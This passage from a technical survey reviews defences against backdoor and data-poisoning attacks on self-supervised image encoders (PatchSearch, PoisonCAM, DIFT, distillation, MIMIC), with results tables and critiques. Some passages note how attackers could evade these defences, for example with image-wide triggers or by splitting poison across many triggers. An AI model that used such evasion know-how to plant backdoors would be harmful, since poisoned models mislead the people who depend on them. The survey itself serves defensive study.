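The window in the third step should be about as large as the trigger, but the defender doesn't know the trigger's size. When Tejankar and colleagues tried ten window sizes from 10 to 200 pixels, the search worked best near the true size of 50 pixels and poorly when the window was far too small or too large.

They suggest choosing the window size at which the poison scores vary most relative to their average. A suitable window gives a few images very high scores and the rest low ones, while an unsuitable one gives most images similar scores. This rule picked the best size in all four cases they tested. But if each trial takes about 1.5 hours, testing ten sizes could take almost as long as pre-training ViT-B.

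PatchSearch worked against some larger triggers. With BYOL and Rottweiler as the target class, it reduced the success rate of a 100 × 100-pixel trigger, which covered about a fifth of the picture, from about 50% to 0.7%. When the attacker pasted the normal trigger five times on each poisoned image, PatchSearch reduced the success rate with ViT-B from 40% to 0.8%.

PatchSearch also worked when the target class came from a different dataset. The attacker added 700 poisoned pictures of one kind of food to ImageNet-100, and the downstream classifier had to distinguish 101 kinds of food. Averaged over four targets, PatchSearch reduced the attack success rate from 63% to 0.6% and clean accuracy from 47.9% to 47.4%.

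On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate fell from 61.9% to 8.2%, close to the 7.4% of a clean encoder. The small network was unnecessary in this test because deleting the most suspicious tenth of the clusters removed all the poisoned images. Accuracy fell by 0.3 points.

### Attacks that PatchSearch misses

Tejankar and colleagues state that PatchSearch assumes the trigger is a patch smaller than the main objects in the picture. A 60-pixel window contains only a small piece of CTRL's image-wide pattern, and pasting that piece elsewhere may have little effect. Nothing about the pattern would make Grad-CAM highlight one part of it over another. The attack in *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning* likewise uses an imperceptible trigger instead of a visible patch.

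An attacker can also give up the small patch deliberately to evade PatchSearch, as Zhang and colleagues did with CorruptEncoder.

More surprisingly, PatchSearch also did badly against Noisy Alignment, which uses a small patch by default. In *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment*, the undefended attack succeeded in 84.8% of cases with MoCo v2 and 97.1% with SimSiam, and PatchSearch lowered these rates by only 24 and 20 percentage points.

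The MoCo v2 result is weak evidence against PatchSearch, because Tejankar and colleagues had already found that the search fails with a ResNet-18 trained by that method. SimSiam is a better test, since its backdoor was very strong and should have been easy to find.

The layout of the poisoned images may explain the failure. Half of each one is an unrelated picture with the trigger at its centre, so these images have less in common than photographs of one class with the same patch and may not form separate clusters. The trigger's position could also contribute, because networks often process only the central square of an image outside training. In a poisoned image twice as wide as it is high, the edge of that square runs through the middle of the trigger. If PatchSearch crops images like this, the input to Grad-CAM contains only half of the trigger.

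### PoisonCAM: finding the patch by covering it

PoisonCAM, from *Erasing Self-Supervised Learning Backdoor by Cluster Activation Masking*, keeps most of PatchSearch, but instead of using Grad-CAM, it covers different parts of an image with black squares and checks whether the image changes cluster. Covering the trigger should move a poisoned image out of the trigger's cluster, while covering background should have little effect.

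For each image it examines, PoisonCAM places 256 black squares of 60 × 60 pixels, one at a time, at random positions. A square gets a score of 1 if covering that area moves the image out of the cluster where most of the masked copies fall. Otherwise its score is the distance from the image's feature vector to the cluster's centre, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Let $a_j$ be the score of square $j$, and let $m_j(x)$ be 1 if that square covers pixel $x$ and 0 if it does not. The pixel's value on the heat map is

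$$A(x) = \frac{\sum_j m_j(x)\,a_j}{\sum_j m_j(x)}$$

Each pixel's score is the average score of the squares that covered it. On a picture 224 pixels wide, about 18 squares cover each pixel. PoisonCAM takes the window with the highest total as the suspected trigger, then continues much as PatchSearch does.

PoisonCAM's masking adds fairly little computation. PatchSearch already makes 1,000 passes through the encoder to test the pasted window for each image it scores, and the masking adds 256. But PoisonCAM still needs two pre-training runs.

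With ViT-B, a 0.5% poisoning ratio and Rottweiler as the target class, 96% of the top 100 windows found by PoisonCAM reportedly contained the trigger, compared with 3% for PatchSearch. The PatchSearch results in this comparison come from a new run with its official code, and that run did far worse than the original. The table shows averages over ten targets, all in per cent except the number of images removed.

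| Method | Recall | Precision | Images removed | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchSearch, original results | 98.8 | 48.3 | 1,567 | 0.8 | 70.2 |
| PatchSearch, re-run | 84.4 | 5.4 | 12,808 | 4.8 | 66.9 |
| PoisonCAM | 98.7 | 49.3 | 1,571 | 0.7 | 69.7 |

PoisonCAM's results are almost the same as those Tejankar and colleagues originally reported for PatchSearch. At a 1% poisoning ratio, PoisonCAM's precision was 64.3%, compared with 59.5% in the original PatchSearch results and 20.9% in the re-run. PoisonCAM may therefore be a modest improvement when PatchSearch works as first reported.

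The difference between the two PatchSearch runs is hard to explain. For the Rottweiler target, all of the top 20 images were poisoned in one of Tejankar and colleagues' tests, but only 10% of the top 20 windows in the re-run contained the trigger. The backdoor in the re-run was stronger before any defence, which should have made the trigger easier to find. Either something went wrong in the re-run, or PatchSearch is sensitive to details that differ between training runs. Such sensitivity would be a serious weakness, because a defender has no way to check recall.

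Even with so few correct windows, the re-run reduced the Rottweiler attack's success rate from 63.9% to 0.4%. It was less effective for two other targets, leaving success rates of 24.5% for a laptop and 15.1% for a pirate ship. PoisonCAM lowered these to 2.4% and 0.2%.

PoisonCAM also found more of the triggers than the re-run PatchSearch when the attacker used two or three targets at once, each with its own patch. But its published tests use only patch triggers, and a black square cannot hide a pattern that covers the whole image.

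## DIFT: finding poisoned images by density while the encoder trains

PatchSearch looks for small patches, so it can miss triggers that cover the whole image. DIFT (Density-Based Identification and Fine-Tuning) instead finds poisoned images during training by their feature vectors, which tend to lie unusually close together when images share a trigger. On CIFAR-10 with SimCLR, it reduced CTRL's attack success rate from 99.0% to 2.0%, while clean accuracy fell by 0.4 points. It requires a few trusted images of every class.

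Li, Pang and colleagues (2023) proposed searching for poisoned images by density in *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks*. Several of them had also designed CTRL. They first asked why defences from supervised learning do so badly against contrastive backdoors.

### How the trigger mixes with the target class

To compare the two kinds of learning, they used the same triggers for both, CTRL's frequency pattern and a 5 × 5-pixel patch. They trained ResNet-18s and poisoned 1% of the training images, all from the target class.

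A supervised network learns the trigger separately from everything else, because the trigger alone is enough to predict the label. Its loss on poisoned images drops much faster than its loss on clean ones. In contrastive training the two losses fall at about the same pace.

The feature vectors also differ. Li and colleagues took 800 images of each class and 800 poisoned images, which they treated as an extra class. For each of 1,000 other clean images of the target class, they found the $k$ nearest neighbours in this collection. If $n_c(x)$ of the neighbours of image $x$ belong to class $c$, the entanglement ratio of that class is

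$$\text{ER}(c) = \frac{1}{1000}\sum_x \frac{n_c(x)}{k}$$

With MoCo on CIFAR-100, about 31% of the neighbours were poisoned images, roughly as many as came from the target class. In supervised networks, poisoned images were no more common among the neighbours than images of any other wrong class.

The mixing also happens at every depth of the encoder. A classifier built on an early layer of a poisoned SimCLR encoder had 64.5% accuracy and a 15.2% attack success rate. At the deepest layer, the figures were 83.1% and 86.4%. Using only the early layer would avoid most of the backdoor but lower accuracy by 18.6 points.

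The attacker cannot simply make the trigger stronger, because the backdoor depends on the features of the target class. Against SimCLR on CIFAR-10, a 5 × 5 patch succeeded 57.0% of the time and a 10 × 10 patch succeeded 0.1% of the time. A dominant trigger probably leaves too little of the object in the feature vector to link the trigger to the target class. Supervised attacks kept working as the trigger grew.

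### Supervised defences that fail

Anti-Backdoor Learning flags the images whose loss drops fastest and then makes the network unlearn them. When allowed to flag 1% of the training images, it found 92.8% of the images with CTRL's pattern in supervised training but only 2.4% in contrastive training. Fine-pruning removes neurons that clean images rarely activate. Removing about 240 of them eliminated the supervised backdoor with an acceptable loss of accuracy, but in the contrastive encoder accuracy and attack success fell together until almost no neurons were left. Activation Clustering could not identify the target class even when given the labels.

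The evidence is less clear for some of the other defences. When SCAN wrongly flagged 2% of clean images, it found 28.0% of the images with CTRL's pattern, compared with 68.0% in the supervised network. For the patch, the figures were 76.7% and 85.5%, so SCAN still found most of the patched images.

Neural Cleanse works out the smallest trigger that would send images to each class, and raises an alarm if one class's trigger is unusually small. It missed CTRL's pattern in both the contrastive encoder and the supervised network, where the anomaly scores were 0.72 and 1.47, below the alarm level of 2. STRIP lays other pictures over an image and flags it if the prediction barely changes. At a 1% false alarm rate, it found 0.8% of the patched images in the contrastive case and 2.4% in the supervised case. Its detection rate rose to 30.6% only when the supervised attacker also used wrong labels.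 Both defences therefore fail partly because of the trigger and the choice of poisoned images, whichever way the network is trained.

### Filtering by density, and pruning

Poisoned images mix with the target class, but they lie much closer to one another than clean images do. In a SimCLR encoder, the average distance on a normalised scale was 0.0 between two images with the trigger and at least 0.56 between two clean images of the same class.

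The formula used earlier to explain CTRL suggests how both can be true. If a poisoned image's vector is the mixture $p = (1-\alpha)a + \alpha t$, two poisoned images share the trigger part $\alpha t$, and their difference is

$$p_1 - p_2 = (1-\alpha)(a_1 - a_2)$$

With $\alpha = 0.4$, the trigger reduces the distance between the vectors by 40%. They still contain 60% of the original images' features, which keeps them near the target class.

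Li and colleagues used this crowding to filter out suspected poisoned images. They trained an encoder on the suspect data, grouped its feature vectors with the DBSCAN algorithm, deleted the densest groups and trained a new encoder on the rest. DBSCAN starts a group where an image has enough neighbours within a set distance. They tried minimum group sizes of 30 and 100 on CIFAR-10, using SimCLR for training and CTRL as the attack. All figures except the minimum size are in per cent.

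| Poisoning ratio | Minimum size | Poison found | Clean images flagged | Attack success rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 96.6 | 10.2 | 13.3 | 80.1 |
| 1 | 100 | 80.1 | 0.4 | 43.8 | 81.8 |
| 5 | 30 | 98.8 | 9.8 | 19.9 | 77.8 |
| 5 | 100 | 97.8 | 0.4 | 59.8 | 78.1 |

Without a defence, the 1% attack succeeded in 98.3% of cases, and accuracy was 82.1%. The smaller minimum size missed about 17 of the 500 poisoned images but deleted some 5,000 clean ones. The larger size deleted only about 200 clean images but missed 100 poisoned ones. Those made up 0.2% of the training set, and the attack still worked almost half the time. At the higher poisoning ratio, 55 missed images were enough for the attack to succeed in 59.8% of cases, so a filter like this has to find nearly all the poisoned images.

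A slower algorithm, OPTICS, found 99.6% of the poisoned images at the 1% ratio without flagging any clean ones, but it took 1.5 hours instead of about 10 seconds. The extra time may be acceptable, since the defence has to train a second encoder anyway.

Li and colleagues also tried a form of pruning that needs no images. It uses the network's weights to compute an upper limit on how strongly each channel, or feature map, can react to a change in its input. It then removes channels whose limit exceeds $\mu + u\sigma$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and spread of the limits in that layer. If $\mu = 5$, $\sigma = 1$ and $u = 2.4$, it removes every channel with a limit above 7.4.

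Pruning the poisoned SimCLR encoder with $u = 2.4$ left an attack success rate of 14.3% and an accuracy of 80.4%. Only values of $u$ between 2.2 and 3.0 worked well, whereas the supervised network allowed 1.8 to 6.5. A good value is found by looking for the bend in the curve of accuracy against $u$, so a defender needs labelled images after all. Pruning also helped after a poor filtering run, lowering the attack success rate from the 43.8% in the table to 12.6%, though accuracy fell from 81.8% to 79.6%.

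### How DIFT searches

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *DIFT*, move the density search into training, so that the defender can repair the encoder midway without starting again. After each epoch, DIFT goes through these steps:

1. Compute the feature vector of every training image and its distance $d_k$ to its $k$-th nearest neighbour.
2. Select the images with the highest density, $\rho(x) = 1/d_k(x)$, as candidates.
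3. Measure how far each candidate is from a set of trusted images called anchors, ten for each class.
4. Split the candidates into near and far ones with a Gaussian mixture, which describes the distances as overlapping bell curves, and keep the far ones.
5. Keep only images that earlier epochs also flagged, until the set stops changing.

The anchors are there because clean images can crowd together too. A benign image should lie near the anchors of at least one class, whatever its density. DIFT therefore uses the average distance to the nearest class. If $a_{i,1}, \ldots, a_{i,n}$ are the anchors of class $i$, then

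$$\text{MinDist}(x) = \min_i \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \lVert x - a_{i,j} \rVert$$

Suppose each feature vector has only two numbers. Three poisoned images lie at (3, 0), (3.1, 0) and (3, 0.1), and three almost identical clean photographs of an aeroplane lie at (0, 0), (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1). With $k = 2$, the first image in each trio has a density of 1/0.1 = 10. A typical clean image whose second-nearest neighbour is 0.8 away has a density of 1.25, so both trios become candidates.

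If each class now has two anchors, at (0, 1) and (0, −1) for aeroplanes and at (6, 1) and (6, −1) for trucks, the clean image at (0, 0) has a MinDist of 1. The poisoned image at (3, 0) has a MinDist of 3.16, since it is that far from every anchor. The Gaussian mixture separates the two trios, and DIFT flags the poisoned one.

These steps avoid false alarms but miss some poisoned images, for instance at the edges of the dense region. Once the flagged set is stable, DIFT extends it by label spreading. It labels the flagged images 1, the anchors −1 and everything else 0, then spreads the labels between images with similar vectors. It treats all images that end up with the label 1 as poisoned. In the tests on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, this raised recall sharply but sometimes lowered precision.

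### Pushing the poisoned images apart

DIFT then fine-tunes the encoder on the flagged images alone. Training normally draws vectors together or apart depending on which images they come from, but here the aim is just to spread them out. For $n$ flagged images with vectors $x_1, \ldots, x_n$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ft}} = -\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \neq j}\sqrt{\lVert x_i - x_j\rVert^2 + \epsilon} + \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert x_i\rVert^2$$

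The first term is the negative average distance between two flagged images, so the loss falls as they move apart. The tiny constant $\epsilon$ keeps the calculation stable. The second term penalises long vectors, since the encoder could otherwise increase the distances without limit by lengthening the vectors.

In the example, the three poisoned images are 0.114 apart on average. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the loss is −0.114 + 0.092 = −0.02. If fine-tuning moved them to (3, 0), (0, 3) and (−3, 0), the average distance would be 4.83 and the loss would be −4.83 + 0.09 = −4.74.

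This loss only spreads the clustered images apart. It doesn't move them to where they belong, so training on the remaining images has to restore useful features. MoCo and BYOL keep a second copy of the encoder, which would still contain the backdoor, so DIFT overwrites it with the fine-tuned weights and empties MoCo's queue. Training then resumes without the flagged images, with the learning rate reset to its starting value.

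### Results against CTRL

Zhu and colleagues compared DIFT with the two defences from the earlier paper: filtering with DBSCAN followed by retraining, and the same with pruning added. The attack was CTRL at a poisoning ratio of 1%. They shrank the ImageNet-100 images to 64 × 64 pixels. All encoders in the table started from poisoned data, and all figures are percentages.

| Dataset and method | Success: no defence | Success: filter and retrain | Success: with pruning too | Success: DIFT | Accuracy: no defence | Accuracy: DIFT |
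|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SimCLR | 99.0 | 47.4 | 13.1 | 2.0 | 87.4 | 87.0 |
| CIFAR-10, MoCo | 97.8 | 51.9 | 14.6 | 2.5 | 82.5 | 80.5 |
| CIFAR-10, BYOL | 98.4 | 52.4 | 27.7 | 1.5 | 83.4 | 83.2 |
| CIFAR-100, SimCLR | 96.2 | 74.7 | 35.3 | 0.7 | 49.4 | 48.1 |
| CIFAR-100, MoCo | 95.9 | 65.6 | 29.8 | 0.0 | 46.1 | 45.4 |
| CIFAR-100, BYOL | 96.0 | 63.0 | 33.4 | 0.0 | 48.9 | 47.9 |
| ImageNet-100, SimCLR | 49.1 | 37.1 | 19.2 | 5.3 | 50.2 | 45.9 |
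| ImageNet-100, MoCo | 67.1 | 48.8 | 27.7 | 5.2 | 48.8 | 45.5 |
| ImageNet-100, BYOL | 53.8 | 41.6 | 22.3 | 3.6 | 49.0 | 44.6 |

On both CIFAR datasets, the attack success rate that remains after DIFT looks like ordinary classification error. A CIFAR-10 classifier that is wrong 13% of the time and spreads its mistakes evenly would put about 1.4% of images from other classes in the target class. On ImageNet-100, the same calculation gives about 0.5%, so the remaining success rate of 3.6% to 5.3% is probably partly due to the backdoor.

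Accuracy also fell most on ImageNet-100, by 3.3 to 4.4 points. Filtering and retraining lowered it by 3.7 to 4.5 points there, so the loss doesn't seem specific to fine-tuning. Both methods delete clean images by mistake, which may explain part of the loss. Adding pruning raised the loss to between 5.1 and 6.3 points.

DIFT's lead over the other two defences may be smaller than the table suggests. The 47.4% and 13.1% for SimCLR on CIFAR-10 are close to the 43.8% and 12.6% that Li and colleagues got with a minimum group size of 100, which they chose to imitate a badly tuned filter. With a minimum size of 30, filtering alone reached 13.3%. The comparison of attack success rates also omits OPTICS, which found almost all the poison in their test.

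The fine-tuning step was essential. Without it, 86.4% of the triggered images still went to the target class on CIFAR-10 with SimCLR. By the time DIFT has identified the poison, the encoder has already learned the backdoor, and further training on clean images barely weakens it. PatchSearch avoids this problem by training a second encoder from scratch, whereas DIFT trains only one but searches for neighbours after every epoch. The search need not end very early, and Zhu and colleagues illustrate it with epochs 100 to 140.

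### What the anchors require

DIFT needs ten anchors per class, whereas many earlier defences use 5% of the training data as trusted images. For CIFAR-10, that is 100 images instead of 2,500. The difference shrinks as the number of classes grows, because CIFAR-100 has the same number of training images but needs 1,000 anchors.

The larger problem is that someone has to know the classes and sort the anchors into them. A developer who scrapes unlabelled pictures from the web has no list of classes, and any list he makes will be incomplete. Web collections also contain many near-copies, such as logos and product photographs. If a group of near-copies belongs to no listed class, its images will be close together and far from every anchor, as poisoned images are, so DIFT would probably flag them.

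A similar problem could arise when there is no attack. Every dataset has some images with the highest density, and a Gaussian mixture can split almost any set of distances in two. Checking the result against earlier epochs removes flags that come and go, but harmless images that are flagged consistently would stay flagged. The paper's main experiments all use poisoned data, so they do not show how much DIFT lowers the accuracy of an encoder trained on clean data.

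The anchor test also seems to conflict with the earlier finding that poisoned images mix with the target class. If they mixed completely, they would lie near that class's anchors and MinDist would not flag them. Yet Zhu and colleagues found the two groups well separated in a SimCLR encoder on CIFAR-10. The mixture formula may explain this. Adding the trigger moves the poisoned images away from the centre of their class by $\alpha$ times the distance between that centre and the trigger's vector. They can then be among the nearest neighbours of many target-class images and still be unusually far from the class as a whole. The formula also implies that a small $\alpha$ makes the images less crowded and closer to the anchors, so a weaker trigger should be harder to find.

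### When poison does not crowd together

DIFT can also miss poisoned images when few of them share a trigger. If only $k$ do, each has $k-1$ poisoned neighbours, so its $k$-th nearest neighbour is a clean image. In the two-number example, removing one poisoned image would leave the other two with a density no higher than that of ordinary images. An attacker could exploit this by dividing 500 poisoned images among 25 triggers, with 20 images for each, but this would also weaken the attack. When the DBSCAN filter missed about 17 poisoned images, the retrained encoder had little of the backdoor left.

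Dai and colleagues provide independent evidence on crowding. They measured the average cosine similarity of clean images from many classes before and after adding the trigger. The increase shows how much the trigger draws different images together. For CTRL on CIFAR-10, the increase was 0.31 with SimCLR, 0.20 with SimSiam and 0.12 with BYOL. The attack's success rates ranked the three methods in the same order. With MoCo v2, where the attack failed, the increase was only 0.007. The attack also failed on full-size ImageNet-100 images, where the increase was at most 0.0002.

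This is partly reassuring, since CTRL's images failed to cluster only where the backdoor did not work. But clustering and attack success are less closely linked across attacks. BLTO raised the similarity by 0.07 to 0.13 on CIFAR-10 and succeeded more than 90% of the time, while SSL-Backdoor raised it by 0.05 to 0.16 and never succeeded more than 39% of the time. A strong backdoor therefore need not produce an especially tight cluster. These measurements use test images with the trigger, whereas DIFT examines the poisoned training images, so they do not show directly whether DIFT would detect BLTO.

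The same caution applies to CorruptEncoder, whose poisoned images have different backgrounds. These images have less in common than photographs of one class with the same pattern, so they may be more scattered. Zhu and colleagues report in an appendix that DIFT also works against CorruptEncoder and SSL-Backdoor, but their description of the attacker covers only triggers added to pictures of the target class. They used a poisoning ratio of 1% throughout, twice that in the original CorruptEncoder tests.

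### Whether the theorem explains the crowding

Zhu and colleagues call the crowding an inherent behaviour of a backdoored model and support this with a theorem that sets an upper limit on the expected distance between any two inputs' feature vectors after $K$ training steps. The limit depends on the poisoning ratio $\gamma$ and on a number $C \geq 1$, which measures how much closer two images become, pixel by pixel, when both receive the trigger. They conclude that if $\gamma$ and $C$ are large enough, any two inputs get nearly identical vectors.

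That conclusion applies equally to clean and poisoned images, so it cannot explain why only the poisoned ones crowd together. It also does not apply to the encoders in the experiments. It would make them useless, yet the SimCLR encoder classified 87.4% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly.

The limit also hardly depends on the poison. After rearranging, $\gamma$ and $C$ appear only in the term

$$\frac{D}{B}\left(1 - \gamma^2\left(1 - \frac{1}{C}\right)\right)$$

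where $B$ is the batch size and $D$ is twice the largest allowed length of an input. With 1% poison, $\gamma^2$ is 0.0001, so the poison lowers this term by at most one part in ten thousand, even if $C$ is enormous. And $C$ is probably close to 1 for CTRL. If the attacker adds the same pattern to two images, the difference between them stays the same, and with $C = 1$ the effect of the poison on the limit disappears. The other terms do not depend on the poison at all, and the limit as a whole grows with the number of training steps.

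A second result, stated as a proposition, does deal with pairs of poisoned images. However, it assumes the crowding it is supposed to explain, because it takes as given that adding the trigger to two images brings their feature vectors closer together by some factor greater than 1. The case for density as a sign of poison therefore depends on the measurements, which are strongest for CTRL on small images.

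## Distilling or repairing a finished encoder with clean images

PatchSearch and DIFT both need the encoder's training images. A developer who downloads a finished encoder usually doesn't have these, but can still repair it with other images known to be free of poison. Saha and colleagues proposed one such repair together with their attack, SSL-Backdoor. They train a new encoder, the student, to imitate the backdoored one, the teacher, using only trusted images. This removes nearly all of the backdoor, but with trusted data equal to 5% of the pre-training set, it also lowers accuracy by 12 to 18 points. Two later repairs, MIMIC and SSL-Cleanse, reduce accuracy much less.

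### Copying similarities between images

Distillation trains a student model to imitate a teacher model. The student usually copies the teacher's class probabilities, but an encoder doesn't output any. Saha and colleagues therefore used CompRess, which describes each image by its similarity to a random set of other images, called anchors.

Let $t(x)$ be the teacher's feature vector for image $x$ and $s(x)$ the student's, both scaled to length 1. For anchors $a_1, \ldots, a_n$ and a temperature $\tau$, the teacher's similarities become the probabilities

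$$p_i = \frac{e^{t(x)\cdot t(a_i)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{t(x)\cdot t(a_j)/\tau}}$$

The student's probabilities $q_i$ follow the same formula with $s(x)$ in place of $t(x)$. In the version that Saha and colleagues chose, the anchors' vectors come from the teacher in both cases. The student then learns by lowering

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

which is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree. Suppose there are two anchors, a dog and a car, and $\tau$ is 0.2. The teacher gives a new picture of a dog similarities of 0.9 and 0.1, so its probabilities are 98% and 2%. An untrained student that finds both anchors equally similar has 50% and 50%, for a loss of 0.60.

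The teacher encodes clean images much as a clean encoder would. If no trusted image contains the trigger, the student is never trained on the teacher's response to it, so it should not learn to link the trigger to the target class. But the student also learns the teacher's useful behaviour only from the trusted images, and has to generalise to all others. For ImageNet-100, 25% of the training set is about 32,000 images and 5% is about 6,300, or 63 per class.

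### How much accuracy the student loses

Saha and colleagues tested distillation on MoCo v2 encoders at a poisoning ratio of 1%. Zhang and colleagues tested it against CorruptEncoder in their usual set-up. The table shows clean accuracy and attack success rate, in per cent, for encoders that started from poisoned data. It includes two defences that need no trusted data.

| Defence | SSL-Backdoor: accuracy | SSL-Backdoor: success | CorruptEncoder: accuracy | CorruptEncoder: success |
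|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.1 | 34.0 | 61.2 | 89.9 |
| Distillation, 5% trusted data | 32.1 | 1.1 | 49.4 | 1.1 |
| Distillation, 10% | 38.3 | 0.9 | – | – |
| Distillation, 20% | – | – | 58.7 | 1.0 |
| Distillation, 25% | 44.6 | 0.8 | – | – |
| PatchSearch | 49.4 | 1.0 | – | – |
| Localised cropping | – | – | 56.3 | 0.9 |

The smallest trusted set removed the backdoor about as well as the largest. The triggered images still classified as the target class are probably ordinary errors, because the weaker students also put more images without the trigger in that class.

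Accuracy depends much more on the amount of trusted data. Saha and colleagues lost 5.5 points with 25% trusted data and 18 points with 5%, while Zhang and colleagues lost 2.5 points with 20% and 11.8 with 5%. Saha and colleagues trained their linear probe on only about 13 labelled images per class, which may have made good results harder to get from a weak encoder. Distilling an encoder trained on clean data lowered accuracy by similar amounts, 2.6 and 11.3 points, so an owner who distils as a precaution loses this accuracy even if there was no attack.

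Localised cropping was 6.9 points more accurate than distillation with 5% trusted data, but 2.4 points less accurate than distillation with 20%. If distillation's accuracy rose linearly between those two amounts, it would match localised cropping at about 16%, or 20,000 trusted images. However, localised cropping has to be in place before training starts, so it can't help with a finished encoder.

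PatchSearch's accuracy lead over distillation grows from 5 points to 17 as the trusted data shrinks from 25% to 5%. Tejankar and colleagues also object that trusted data is hard to obtain for this kind of training and may have its own biases, which the student could pick up. For example, if the trusted photographs come from an agency that sells few night-time pictures, the student will learn little about night scenes, even if the teacher handles them well.

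### Poisoned data and tampered weights

Someone who downloads an encoder can also face attacks on its weights, such as BadEncoder, which trains a clean encoder further until images with the trigger get nearly the same feature vectors as images of the target class. Because the attacker controls the training, the backdoor is usually stronger than one planted through poisoned images. The CompRess tests described above used only poisoned data.

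Han, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Can Distillation Mitigate Backdoor Attacks in Pre-trained Encoders?*, tested both kinds of attack on ResNet-18 encoders trained on CIFAR-10 with SimCLR. They gave the defender 2,500 trusted images, 5% of the training set. The defender fine-tuned the backdoored encoder on these images and used it as the teacher. The student learned to copy the teacher's attention maps, which show where in an image each layer responds most strongly. They compared three starting points for the student. The table gives average percentages over three downstream tasks (traffic signs, house numbers and STL10's everyday objects).

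| Repair | BadEncoder: accuracy | BadEncoder: success | SSL-Backdoor: accuracy | SSL-Backdoor: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.9 | 99.2 | 72.8 | 62.0 |
| Fine-tuning only | 68.0 | 21.6 | 69.8 | 13.9 |
| Student starts as the backdoored encoder | 69.5 | 27.5 | 70.7 | 9.3 |
| Student starts from random weights | 70.2 | 17.5 | 69.5 | 5.9 |
| Student first trained on the trusted images | 68.8 | 15.3 | 70.2 | 8.9 |

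Every repair removed less of the backdoor and reduced accuracy more when the attacker had tampered with the weights. A student that started as a copy of the backdoored encoder did worst against BadEncoder, presumably because it inherited weights that the attacker had tuned. A student trained from scratch doesn't inherit them. Results also differed widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. In the last row, BadEncoder succeeded in 28.5% of cases with house numbers and 5.1% with traffic signs.

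Fine-tuning alone removed much of the backdoor in these tests, and it is the usual starting point for repairing image-text encoders such as CLIP. Tejankar and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of a ViT-B encoder trained on poisoned data, using the 1% of labelled images meant for the downstream classifier. Accuracy rose from 70.6% to 72.2%, and the attack success rate fell from 34.5% to 13.9%, which is still a serious problem. This approach also requires the developer to store a separate encoder for every task.

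Distillation also lowered the success rate of CTRL from 44.1% to 9.7% and of DRUPE, another attack on the weights, from 76.7% to 11.4%. BLTO's success rate fell only from 52.5% to 41.0%. Han and colleagues suggest that BLTO's tuned trigger mixes the backdoor with ordinary features. This fits the earlier finding that the trigger also works on encoders trained on clean data. If the trigger resembles the target class, any student that learns to recognise the class will probably respond to the trigger too.

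### MIMIC: copying some layers more closely than others

Fine-tuning on a few thousand images makes an encoder lose part of what it had learned, so the fine-tuned teachers were already less accurate, which limits what their students can learn. *Mutual Information Guided Backdoor Mitigation for Pre-trained Encoders* (Han, Sun and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses the backdoored encoder itself as the teacher. Its method, MIMIC, starts the student from random weights and tries to control what the student copies.

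Training lowers the sum of three losses. The first makes the student's final feature vectors match the teacher's. The second is the ordinary contrastive loss on the trusted images. The third compares attention maps layer by layer. If $A_{l,i}$ is the output of channel $i$ in layer $l$ of the teacher, the attention map of that layer is

$$M_l = \sum_i |A_{l,i}|^p$$

where $p$ sets how much strong responses stand out. With a prime for the student's maps, the third loss is

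$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{att}} = \sum_l \beta_l \left\lVert \frac{M_l}{\lVert M_l\rVert} - \frac{M'_l}{\lVert M'_l\rVert} \right\rVert$$

The weight $\beta_l$ sets how closely the student has to follow layer $l$. MIMIC derives it from mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. A small network estimates the mutual information $m_l$ between each layer's output and the final feature vector on trusted images. The weights are then

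$$\beta_l = \alpha_0 + \alpha_1\,\frac{m_l - \bar m}{\sigma_m}$$

where $\bar m$ and $\sigma_m$ are the mean and spread of the estimates, and $\alpha_0$ and $\alpha_1$ are constants. With estimates of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four layers, $\alpha_0 = 1$ and $\alpha_1 = 0.5$, the weights are 0.33, 0.78, 1.22 and 1.67.

The reasoning behind these weights is doubtful. For clean images, the estimates rose towards the last layer, while for images with the trigger they stayed close to zero throughout. Han, Sun and colleagues conclude that the useful knowledge is mostly in the last layer, and support this with a theorem that mutual information with the final vector cannot fall from one layer to the next. But this holds for any network in which each layer depends only on the one before, and for images with the trigger as well as clean ones. The estimates for images with the trigger may be low because the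 trigger gives them all nearly the same feature vector, which would leave little uncertainty to reduce, wherever the backdoor is. Li and colleagues' measurements on CTRL suggest that the deepest layers contain most of the backdoor as well as most of the useful features.

The attention loss seems to matter. When the student copied only the teacher's final vectors and trained with the contrastive loss, 69.0% of the images with the trigger still went to the target class. This is surprising because the student started from random weights and trained on trusted images, and it weakens the simple argument that a backdoor cannot pass to the student if the trigger never appears. The type of trigger may explain the result. The attacker used a plain white square of 10 × 10 pixels, and many clean photographs contain white areas. If the teacher responds to those areas a little as it does to the trigger,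 the student can learn the response from clean images. Saha and colleagues used patches of random colours, which are much rarer in ordinary photographs.

The full method did much better. Averaged over six combinations of pre-training data and downstream task, MIMIC with 2,000 trusted images lowered BadEncoder's attack success rate from 97.7% to 8.1% and SSL-Backdoor's from 50.7% to 9.8%. Fine-tuning on the same images left both rates at about 17%. Part of the attack success remaining after MIMIC is ordinary error, because on some tasks clean classifiers also assign a noticeable share of the images with the white square to the target class.

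Average accuracy rose slightly after the repair, from 76.3% to 76.8% for BadEncoder and from 72.9% to 74.5% for SSL-Backdoor. For BadEncoder, the whole gain came from the two tests on house numbers, where accuracy rose by 6.6 and 7.5 points. In the other four tests, it fell by 2.0 to 3.8 points. These losses are probably a better guide to how accuracy would change for most users, because house numbers have little in common with the animals and vehicles in the pre-training data. For SSL-Backdoor, accuracy fell in only one of the six tests, by 3.2 points on traffic signs.

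### SSL-Cleanse: reconstructing the trigger and training it away

Distillation is meant to keep the trigger away from the student, whereas *SSL-Cleanse* (Zheng, Xue and colleagues, 2023) estimates what the trigger looks like, pastes it on clean images and teaches the encoder to ignore it. It searches for triggers as Neural Cleanse does, but uses clusters of feature vectors in place of classes, so it needs no labels.

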